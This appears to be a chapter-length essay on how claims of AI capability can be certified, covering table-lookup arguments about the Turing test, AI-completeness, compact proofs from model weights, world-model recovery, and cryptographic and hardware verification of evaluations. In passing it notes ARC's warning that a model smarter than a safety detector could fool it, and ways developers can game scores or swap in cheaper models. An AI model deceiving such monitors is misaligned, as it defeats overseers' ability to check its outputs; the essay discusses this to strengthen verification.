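Block suggested that a smaller machine might do as well as most people by combining a few trees with tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program. ELIZA picked out key words and turned them into a therapist's questions. Drew McDermott (2013) doubts, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, that any short list of tricks would be enough.

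McDermott limits the judge to 500 characters per message, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words. That still allows about 10³⁶⁷ messages at each turn, so a table covering 50 turns would need roughly 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ entries. (McDermott's own total, 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, is lower than these figures imply.) Storing the judge's name in a variable, instead of keeping a separate branch for each name, removes a great many branches but barely reduces the total. To shrink the table to a practical size, programmers would have to work out how to represent grammar, facts and changes of topic. That is ordinary AI research, and the resulting program would no longer be a trivial machine.

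McDermott also questions whether the full table would be unintelligent. Suppose a program accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's thinking by reading a message, working out a reply, updating its memory and repeating. An automatic procedure could replace the first round with a separate branch for every possible message, each with its reply already worked out, and then do the same for every later round. Doing this for an hour's worth of rounds would produce Block's table. No step changes how the program behaves, and McDermott finds no point at which its intelligence would disappear.

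This argument has a weak point, because the procedure has to run the model on every possible message to work out the replies in advance. The thinking therefore happens before the test, as it does with Block's writers. McDermott himself rules out tables written by actors, on the grounds that they only pass on the actors' thoughts. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, avoids the problem by defending the more radical view that internal wiring makes no difference to whether a system thinks.

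A certificate does not depend on settling this dispute. Barring an extremely unlikely accident, a complete table could exist only if something able to hold all those conversations had produced it. A pass would therefore still be evidence of capability, though perhaps the builder's rather than the machine's.

### What a pass leaves open

Ruling out a table of memorised answers is not nearly enough to show general capability. Suppose the judge picks two random 30-digit numbers and asks for their product. There are nearly 10⁶⁰ such pairs, too many to store on Earth, but a program of a few dozen lines can multiply any of them. Passing this test would rule out a stored table but show only that the machine can multiply.

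A larger system might combine a thousand narrow programs with a good way of choosing among them. It would be compact enough to meet the storage limit but could still fail on a subject that none of the programs covers, and the judge would discover this only by asking about that subject. The sampling step limits how often the system fails, but only on questions drawn in the same way as the judge's.

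Shieber's probabilities assume that the judge draws sequences independently and uniformly from all the possible ones. A judge who did this literally would type gibberish every time, because only about one in 10⁶²¹ of the roughly 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ strings of 500 keyboard characters meets McDermott's rules on common words. A machine could then reply sensibly by always answering "Sorry, I can't read that".

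Human judges avoid gibberish, but their questions tend to be predictable. If they choose from a million familiar questions and start a new conversation each time, a machine could pass using a table of a million answers, which would fit on a phone. Choosing one question from a million provides only about 20 bits of unpredictability. How well the test rules out memorisation therefore depends on how unpredictable the questions are, and a long conversation that follows a familiar pattern may be a weaker test than one strange question.

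A dishonest judge can remove the unpredictability by asking only questions the machine can handle. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo" and notes that its transcript looks the same as one from an honest test. A transcript is therefore convincing only to the judge who chose the questions, or to people who trust that judge.

The judge also has to know that the machine isn't getting help. In Block's example, a man plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Shieber gives a six-line program that does the same with two judges, relaying each one's messages to the other. Each judge has an intelligent conversation because the replies come from the other judge, and the program needs almost no storage.

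### AI-complete tasks

The choice of questions would matter less if success at one task guaranteed success at all the others. Researchers call such a task AI-complete, by analogy with NP-complete problems in computer science. An NP-complete problem belongs to the class NP, and a fast procedure can translate every other problem in the class into it. One example is deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Factoring a number can be quickly translated into such formulas, so a program that quickly solved every formula could also be used to factor quickly.

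At first people used "AI-complete" loosely. The 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, applied it to problems that seemed to need human-level AI, such as seeing or using language as well as a person does. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) proposed a formal model of computation in which a computer can question a person, and they classified problems by how much work the computer and the person each have to do. To rank 1,000 photographs by beauty, for example, a computer using a standard sorting method would need a person to compare at most about 9,000 of the nearly 500,000 pairs.

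Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), replaces the person with an imaginary oracle that can do whatever any human mind can do. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a fast procedure can turn every other problem the oracle can solve into an instance of it. Yampolskiy argues that the Turing test qualifies, because the judge can type in any problem as a question and read the reply as the solution. Understanding speech also qualifies, since software can read any written question aloud. Chess does not, because a chessboard has no room to encode a question about a hospital's staffing, for example.

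### What a valid reduction needs

A translation of this kind is called a reduction. Yampolskiy's reduction to the Turing test has a gap, because his oracle combines the abilities of all human minds, but a machine can pass the test by resembling one ordinary person. Most people asked how to reform a failing hospital would say they had no idea, and a machine that said so would pass. If the judge instead demanded the best answer that any human could give to every question, passing would mean solving every problem that people can solve, and the reduction would save no testing.

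The translation must also leave the hard part to the solver. If a consultant first has to turn the hospital's troubles into a precise question, some of the ability belongs to the consultant. A correct answer to the translated problem must also yield a correct answer to the original, which requires a definition of "correct". For ambiguous problems, Yampolskiy suggests using an average or aggregate of human answers, but this would count any mistake that most people share as correct.

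A correct translation of one problem into another helps only if the solver can handle the problems it produces. Completeness in computer science concerns solvers that handle every case, whereas AI evaluations usually report averages. Programs that test whether logical formulas can be satisfied routinely solve industrial formulas with millions of variables, but they can't solve one that encodes the factoring of a 617-digit number. The translation from factoring is valid, but success on industrial formulas doesn't show that a program can solve the formulas this translation produces.

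Yampolskiy describes an earlier definition by Ahn and colleagues that comes closer to a capability claim. It specifies a distribution of problems, a success rate and a time limit. Under such a definition, a reduction would also have to turn typical cases of one task into typical cases of the other. Errors can also build up. If a reduction splits one task into 200 questions and needs every answer to be correct, a system with an independent 99% chance of answering each question correctly will complete the task only about 13% of the time.

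These requirements help explain why success at supposedly complete tasks has not carried over to every other task. In 2012, Yampolskiy listed understanding language as a candidate for completeness and classed programming as at least as hard as any complete problem. AI systems now converse fluently and finish long programming projects, but Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that program well are still unreliable at using a computer by looking at its screen.

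This does not contradict any theorem, because most claims of completeness were conjectures. People inferred that a task needed general intelligence because every method they had tried failed. Later systems learned from huge numbers of examples and became good at the ordinary cases, which is enough for a high average score, but the cases that a reduction needs may be rare. To use a system's skill at answering questions as evidence that it can plan hospital reforms, an evaluator would have to check how well it answers questions about hospital reform, and would again need someone to judge the plans.

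## Proofs derived from a model's weights or its world model

The judge in a Turing test sees only what the machine types. A verifier who also has the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can in principle prove how accurate the model is, because the weights determine how it responds to every input.

The simplest way to prove how accurate a model is is to run it on every possible input and count the right answers. The result is exact, but there are usually far too many inputs. A model that reads 20 whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 64²⁰ possible inputs, about 10³⁶. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, and writing one requires understanding how the model works.

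### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to derive proofs of performance from the weights of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each model read four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. They trained 151 models from different random seeds. Each had 8,320 weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

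The models all used much the same method. In a transformer, attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. On average, these models gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copied the number that received the most. In the sequence 50, 10, 20, 30, the 50 gets over 50 billion times as much attention as the 30. In 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets only about 53% of the total, so mistakes are more likely.

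Each proof consists of a calculation on the model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the calculation never returns more than the true accuracy. The verifier checks the argument once, then runs the calculation for each model. This makes the proofs sound, but the calculated lower bound can be too far below the true accuracy to be useful.

The first shortcut relies on attention producing a weighted average. If a model is correct on (50, 10, 10, 30), (50, 20, 20, 30) and a few similar sequences, it must also be correct on (50, 10, 20, 30). The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so Gross and colleagues call the proof cubic. They also wrote 100 "sub-cubic" variants that use more of the mechanism. For example, numbers far below the largest receive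 almost no attention, so these proofs treat them as a group and assume the worst case for the whole group. Together with the brute-force and cubic proofs, these variants make 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one trick for combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
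| Sub-cubic, with a crude limit on one approximation's error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. The last bound is too loose to show that the model does better than picking a number at random, which would be right 1.6% of the time. Among proofs of similar length, bounds tended to be tighter for models whose weights fitted the explanation more closely.

A random sample of 300 sequences would usually certify an accuracy of at least 98%, which is higher than the cubic proof certifies. Unlike the proof, though, sampling has a 5% risk of producing a false certificate.

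### Why small errors compound

A short proof loses accuracy by assuming worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose two parts of a model affect its margin in favour of the right answer. When the last number in the input is low, the first part adds 10 and the second subtracts 4. When it is high, the effects are swapped. The margin is always 6, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gives a lower bound of −8 and can't rule out a mistake.

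The trick in the table reduces this loss by adding the portion of the second effect that depends on the shared number to the first effect before calculating worst cases. In the example, the first effect then always contributes 6 and the second contributes nothing. This raised the certified accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

Approximation errors are harder to handle. The attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices, and one simple component of the product is about 600 times as strong as the next. Ignoring the rest of the product therefore causes little error. But multiplying the matrices in full takes computation that the shortest proofs are meant to avoid. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the four errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude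 larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

Error bounds get looser as a model gets more layers. Suppose each of ten layers adds an error of at most 0.01 and at most doubles any error it receives. The proof has to allow for a final error of 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10. The real error may stay close to 0.01 because the errors mostly cancel, but the proof can't use this unless it shows why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of the cancellation.

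### From arithmetic to stories

Later researchers extended these proofs to other exact tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analysed a network that adds numbers the way a clock face does, so that 9 + 5 = 2. It gave a formal proof of how the network's multilayer perceptron (MLP) does part of this calculation. An MLP passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. The models that find the largest number have no MLP.

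Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations, because a better explanation should yield a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two published accounts of how a network combines the elements of a mathematical group. Both seemed valid, but they contradicted each other. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed account of group operations later yielded such a bound.

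People had to write all these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a general procedure that starts from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. The proof follows only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts everything else as error. The test model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model that writes simple stories and has about 33 million weights.

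In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature made up only 30% of the total at a typical neuron. Penalising the other features during training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder's description stayed almost as accurate. Even so, the procedure gave a meaningful bound only within single MLP layers. Across the whole model, so much error accumulated that the bound guaranteed nothing.

The explanation may also fail when the input is reworded. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which a minor rewording of a sentence about culturing a pathogen activates features about workplace culture instead. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Ladner and Althoff calculated a limit on how far one layer could differ from its simplified stand-in when words are replaced with synonyms. Retraining the stand-in for one layer reduced this limit by about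 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to remain among the strongest. Part of the problem is GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word after 21% of single-word substitutions.

These guarantees cover one layer at a time, for inputs near particular sentences, because current verification tools cannot handle the full model. They also concern whether an explanation is faithful, not how well GPT-2 performs. In this line of work, the useful accuracy bounds for complete models are for small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks. Story writing is the richest task researchers have attempted, and the proof does not yet cover the whole model.

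### Estimating without a proof

A verifier could estimate how errors typically combine instead of assuming that they combine in the worst way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing such methods.

Some averages can be calculated without sampling. A common type of neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this by sampling with a typical error of 0.001 would take about 340,000 samples. In a deep network, the calculation is harder because the inputs to later layers don't follow a bell curve exactly.

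Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, track averages, correlations and the main departures from a bell curve through each layer. They tested the method on networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. With the same amount of computation, the best versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

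The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. A sample of that size would almost never contain such an event.

Knowing a system's structure can help even more. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the failures are independent can estimate each one's probability separately, using about three million samples in total.

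#### Why an estimate is not yet a certificate

Wu and colleagues prove that their method's error is small on average over networks with random weights, but a dishonest developer can choose the weights. Wu and colleagues list adversarially chosen networks as an open problem and think that handling them will probably require information about how the weights were chosen.

The developer might also supply the explanation of the network's structure that the estimator relies on. ARC noticed that this explanation could just contain the answer, which the estimator would then output. ARC's solution, as in interactive proofs, is to ask a randomly chosen question, so a single stored answer is not enough.

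Trained networks are much harder to analyze than random ones, because training creates patterns that the current method doesn't track. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of tiny trained networks as a challenge. One has ten weights and finds the position of the second-largest of two numbers. ARC calculated from the weights that this network makes a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts, very close to the measured rate. The largest network ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 weights.

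The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what several of its neurons do and built a better network by hand, but they can't estimate the original's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as they can by sampling. They would consider doing so a major breakthrough. ARC therefore based a public contest on random networks, as a first step towards trained ones.

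### Agents that must contain a world model

Another approach is to start from the capability and infer what the system must have learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve enough multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, and that anyone who can observe its choices can recover that model.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. A sub-goal might be reaching a certain state or taking a certain action there. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

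Richens and colleagues define a general agent by two numbers, a maximum depth *n* and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 10% and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, a general agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The definition assumes nothing about how the agent works or was trained.

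#### How to recover the model

Suppose a stiff door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it. To test whether the robot has learned this, a verifier gives it the goal of pushing the door 100 times and correctly betting whether it will open at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot's first action commits it to one of the bets.

"More than *r*" is almost certain to win when *r* is 10, and "at most *r*" is almost certain to win when *r* is 50. The verifier raises *r* from 0 to 100 and records where the robot changes its bet. A perfect robot changes at 30, where "at most *r*" first becomes more likely. The verifier therefore concludes that the door opens about 30% of the time. A less reliable robot may change a little early or late, but a very bad bet would reduce its chance of success by more than δ allows. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model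 of the environment.

If *p* is the true probability of an outcome, the recovered probability differs from it by at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The goal of 100 pushes has depth 201. Each push counts as two steps, one for going to the door and pushing it and one for getting a particular result, and the first action adds one more. For *p* = 30%, the largest possible errors are as follows.

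| Maximum depth of goals | Error if δ = 10% | Error if δ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 21.6 percentage points | 29.0 points |
| 201 | 4.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 2,001 | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |

Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model, even if the agent often fails. An agent that pursues only immediate results may need no model at all. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices may reveal nothing about the environment's transition probabilities.

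The bound is weak for rare events. For an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000, the permitted error at depth 201 with δ = 10% is about 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the definition even if its world model gives such an outcome zero probability.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the recovery method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

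### What a recovered model certifies

The theorem shows that a capable agent must have a good model, so a bad model refutes a claim of capability. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of at most 10% for goals of depth up to 201, and the recovery method shows that the agent treats the door that opens 30% of the time as if it opened 45% of the time. The error of 15 percentage points is well above the permitted 4.8, so the claim is false. The verifier has to know the true probability to conclude this. It is easy to find in a simulation, but nobody knows the equivalent probabilities for a hospital's staff.

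An accurate world model does not prove that an agent can achieve goals. Someone could write a program that stores the correct probabilities, makes the right first move for each of the verifier's bets and then stops. The verifier would recover a perfect model from this program, but the program would never achieve a goal. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent not built to fool the verifier can also know its environment well and plan badly. For example, a beginner who has learned the rules of chess can say what each move does to the board, but will lose to a grandmaster.

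A verifier could try to fill this gap by proving that the agent also plans well with its model. That would be another proof about how the agent works and face the same difficulties as the proofs about weights. The theorem's assumptions are also far from the conditions in a real hospital, where managers cannot see everything that matters and the chance that a nurse resigns changes from year to year. Richens and colleagues leave open what agents must know when they see only part of their environment.

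### Writing down what success means

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. The proofs about models that find the largest of four numbers define success as outputting the largest input, and they treat every input sequence as equally likely. Gross and colleagues can instead use any scoring rule and task distribution that can be written down formally. Wu and colleagues suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as suitable areas. The world-model theorem similarly requires each goal to specify which states and actions count as success.

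Nobody can write such a rule for a good hospital plan. Researchers can replace the real aim with one that is easier to state. For the story-writing model, they proved a bound on how well it predicts the text of existing stories, but even a tight bound would not show that the stories it writes are worth reading.

Another substitute is a judge that is itself a neural network. "This judge approves at least 95% of the plans this model writes for these requests" is an exact mathematical statement if both networks' weights and the distribution of requests are fixed. ARC proposes something similar for safety, using a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. The proof or estimate has to cover the judge as well as the model, which makes it much harder. ARC also warns that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. A proof that the judge approves nearly every hospital plan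 would have no sampling error, but it would not show that the plans work.

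## Proving which evaluation was run, and on which model

A score is weak evidence if outsiders cannot tell which test produced it. Suppose a developer announces that its new model correctly answered 87% of the questions on a hard exam. Anyone with the weights and the questions could repeat the exam, but outsiders often have neither. The developer keeps the weights secret to protect its business, and the examiners keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. The test that produced the 87% may then differ in several ways from the one readers assume.

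| What may differ | Example | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The full model took the exam, but customers get a smaller one | A fingerprint of the weights, attached to both the score and later answers |
| Settings | The model reasoned for an hour per question, but the product stops after a minute | A claim that states the settings |
| Tools | The model searched the web and found the answers | A log of every search and its results |
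| Attempts | The model tried each question ten times and kept the best answer | A log of all ten attempts and the rule for choosing |
| Selected runs | The developer ran the whole exam 20 times and published the highest score | A run registered in advance, or run by someone else |

Reporting only the best of many runs can raise a score by several points. If a model has an independent 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its best score in 20 runs will average about 87%. A provider can also save money by changing the model after the exam. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do this, such as serving a smaller model or cutting its reasoning short, and notes that customers cannot detect these changes from the text alone if they are rare enough.

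### Zero-knowledge evaluation

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to support a benchmark score without revealing the model's weights. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover.

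1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight. This commits the developer to one model.
2. The model answers the exam questions as usual.
3. For each answer, the developer generates a proof that a model with that hash turns this question into this answer.
4. The developer publishes the proofs with the score. Anyone can check them, compare the answers with the key and recompute the score.
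5. If a customer later doubts one of the product's answers, the developer has to prove that a model with the same hash produces it.

The proofs resemble those behind Shamir's theorem, but no verifier picks the random test points. The prover has to derive them from a hash of the proof itself, so it can't choose convenient ones. Random masking hides the model's weights but not its general design. A developer who also wants to hide the individual answers can add a proof that covers only the final count.

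Customers don't need to challenge every answer. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 5% of requests, a customer who challenges 59 answers at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one from the cheaper model. The provider will fail that challenge only if the cheaper model's answer differs from the one the promised model would have given.

#### Costs in 2024 and 2026

South and colleagues could produce proofs only for tiny models. One proof for nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters, took 2,781 seconds to produce, and each token a language model generates needs its own proof. Producing the proofs for a 100-token answer one at a time would take more than three days, though computers can produce them in parallel. Checking each proof took under three seconds.

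In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) presented ZkAudit, a system that extends the idea to training. The developer also commits to the training data, proves that training on it produced the weights, and can then prove facts about either. The tests covered small image classifiers and a film recommender. Checking where the recommender ranked a film, to within one percentage point, cost $10.59. Comparing a flower classifier's training images with a copyright holder's work cost $108. The same comparison could show that a developer had not trained on the exam questions, which a proof of the score cannot do. Proving the training itself is expensive, and an audit that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456.

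By late 2026, researchers could generate proofs for much larger models.

| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 minutes per generated token | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes per inference | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

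The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the figures for the last two systems come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The times are not directly comparable, because the hardware differed and the systems prove different things. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to prove that a response came from the model a provider committed to. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows a 1,024-token window, whereas a Sable proof covers a whole reply. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

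Generating these proofs is slow and expensive for everyday use but manageable for an exam. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a response as to compute it, and the proof costs 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens. MMLU has 14,042 questions, and each prompt is about 700 tokens long with worked examples. Proving every answer with Sable would take one graphics card about 62 hours and cost roughly $150. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so they mainly suit models whose weights are already public.

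Long agent tasks would be much harder to prove. At the same rate, proving the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents produced for the Navier–Stokes problem would take one card about 93 years, even with a model of Qwen's size. The proofs would also cover only the model's own calculations. Someone would have to prove separately that the agent's code passed its tests, or that a website returned the page the agent read.

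#### Which version of the model the proof covers

These proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic. Language models normally use rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. Sable therefore converts the model into an integer version. In Solberg's tests, the integer version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions and scored 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original. A proof would certify the integer version's score, so it would help only customers who receive that version.

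Song's system lets the model run as normal and checks random pieces of its computation, allowing for rounding errors. With the default settings, it guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens violate the rules. That is enough to detect a provider that uses a cheaper model throughout, but it protects exam scores poorly because a single token can decide whether a multiple-choice answer is right.

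### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor hashes everything it loads there and signs the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. For an evaluation, the signed record could contain hashes of the weights, the questions and the scoring program, along with the settings and the score. A verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

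*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) compares secure hardware with zero-knowledge proofs for bank regulators, who need to check lending models that banks want to keep private. Secure hardware runs at close to normal speed, but the regulator has to trust the manufacturer, its supply chain and the service that authenticates its chips. Researchers have broken such protection, for example with the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks on Intel's SGX. Someone also has to decide which programs to accept. In a design Anthropic describes, a separate keyserver releases decryption keys only to machines that prove they are secure, so the keyserver's operator makes that decision.

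A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The verifier relies instead on certain mathematical problems being hard and on the checking program being correct. South and colleagues' proofs also depend on secret random numbers from a public ceremony. More than 75 parties had contributed to the ceremony when Waiwitlikhit and colleagues wrote, and the proofs are secure if at least one party destroyed its secret.

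Secure hardware has an advantage when the weights and the questions belong to different parties. Each party can send its secret to the sealed area in encrypted form, and neither sees the other's. In the zero-knowledge procedure, the developer generates the proof, so it must see the questions. Examiners can work around this by releasing new questions after the developer has committed to the weights, but they can use those questions only once.

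Neither method prevents a developer from producing 20 valid proofs or signed records and publishing only the one with the best score. Sable makes this harder by deriving the model's random choices from a number the client supplies. Uddin and colleagues similarly use a number from the examiner to choose which mortgage applications the bank's model has to process, though their trial used a fixed, published number instead of a fresh one. A developer could still enter 20 versions of its model, so it also has to register one version publicly before it receives the number.

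### Outside testers and embedded assessors

An independent tester can prevent some of this selection without cryptography. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, tests leading models on its ARC-AGI puzzles. Its *Official Testing Policy* requires a single run rather than an average of several, and caps the run's cost at $10,000. Tools are off unless the published configuration states otherwise. If ARC Prize leaves out a reasoning level, it has to explain why. Sponsors cannot delay or edit results. An academic panel reviews the policy, but not each result.

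With a single run, there is no best score to pick, but the score still depends on luck. ARC Prize also sends its semi-private tasks to the developer's own servers, so it has to trust the developer to run the named model and to keep a promise not to store the tasks. For unreleased models, the deadline for publishing results is 30 days after release. A developer could therefore have several candidates tested and release only the best, with no deadline for publishing the other scores. However, ARC Prize tells developers not to use its tests as a development tool, and it chooses which models to test.

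Assessors who work inside a company can ask about unpublished runs. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

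Redactions can remove the evidence readers most need. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of what they can't see. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the estimate follows from a committed set of internal results, but not that Anthropic had given METR all the relevant ones.

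### A discovery announced without its method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies told the US government first. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

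*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat. The public has an expert confirmation but nothing to check, and does not know which algorithms are weak, by how much, or how far people guided the models.

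If an attack were fast enough to run, the companies could prove that it works by solving a public challenge, as Lu did for RSA-260. The solution would reveal what they had attacked but not how. If the attack were faster than earlier ones but still too slow to run, they could instead write a Lean proof that a procedure breaks an algorithm within a stated number of steps, then give a zero-knowledge proof that a proof checker accepts the Lean proof. Outsiders would know that the weakness was real without seeing the procedure or having to trust the companies or an agency.

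The claim itself would still help attackers, because it would tell them which algorithm to study and how much faster an attack can be. The companies could reveal less by claiming that the procedure breaks at least one of 20 listed algorithms, but that claim would be less useful to someone deciding which algorithms to replace. Neither version would show whether a model or a person found the attack.

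The zero-knowledge proof would also have to avoid any cryptography that the discovery weakens. South and colleagues' proofs depend on elliptic curves, which also protect much of the internet's traffic, while Sable relies on a hash function. Until the companies name the weakened algorithms, outsiders cannot be sure which proof systems are unaffected.

### An exact score on a poor test

A developer could train a model specifically to do well on one benchmark and then serve that same model to its customers. South and colleagues point out that the model would pass every check and still be bad.

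Faulty data can have the same effect. Uddin and colleagues found that a placeholder code in their mortgage records was distorting the fairness statistic they wanted to certify. They noticed because the code also disrupted the proving process. If the proof had gone through, it would have certified the distorted figure.

Proofs and signed records certify that a particular computation took place. Evidence that its result measures general capability has to come from the choice of tasks, the quality of the grading and the reasons for expecting the result to hold on untested tasks.

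## Why very general predictors cannot be proved general

An evaluator could avoid arguments about which tasks to include by including every task that a computer can set. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines a measure that combines an agent's performance in all computable environments into one number, giving more weight to simpler environments. The definition is exact, but nobody can calculate the number. Legg had already proved a related limit in 2006 for the simpler task of predicting sequences of bits. Beyond a certain level of generality, no proof can establish that a predictor is that general.

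### The Legg–Hutter measure

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment, a computer program that may use randomness, returns an observation and a reward. The rewards from one environment add up to at most 1. *V*(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ.

One of their environments is a playground slide. In turn *k*, an agent resting at the bottom earns 2^(−*k*−4), and an agent sliding down earns 2^(−*k*), which is 16 times as much. But an agent must climb for one turn before it can slide, and climbing earns nothing, so an agent that looks only one turn ahead never climbs.

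The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, *K*(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments.

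Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights so that their measure, like intelligence tests, favours agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

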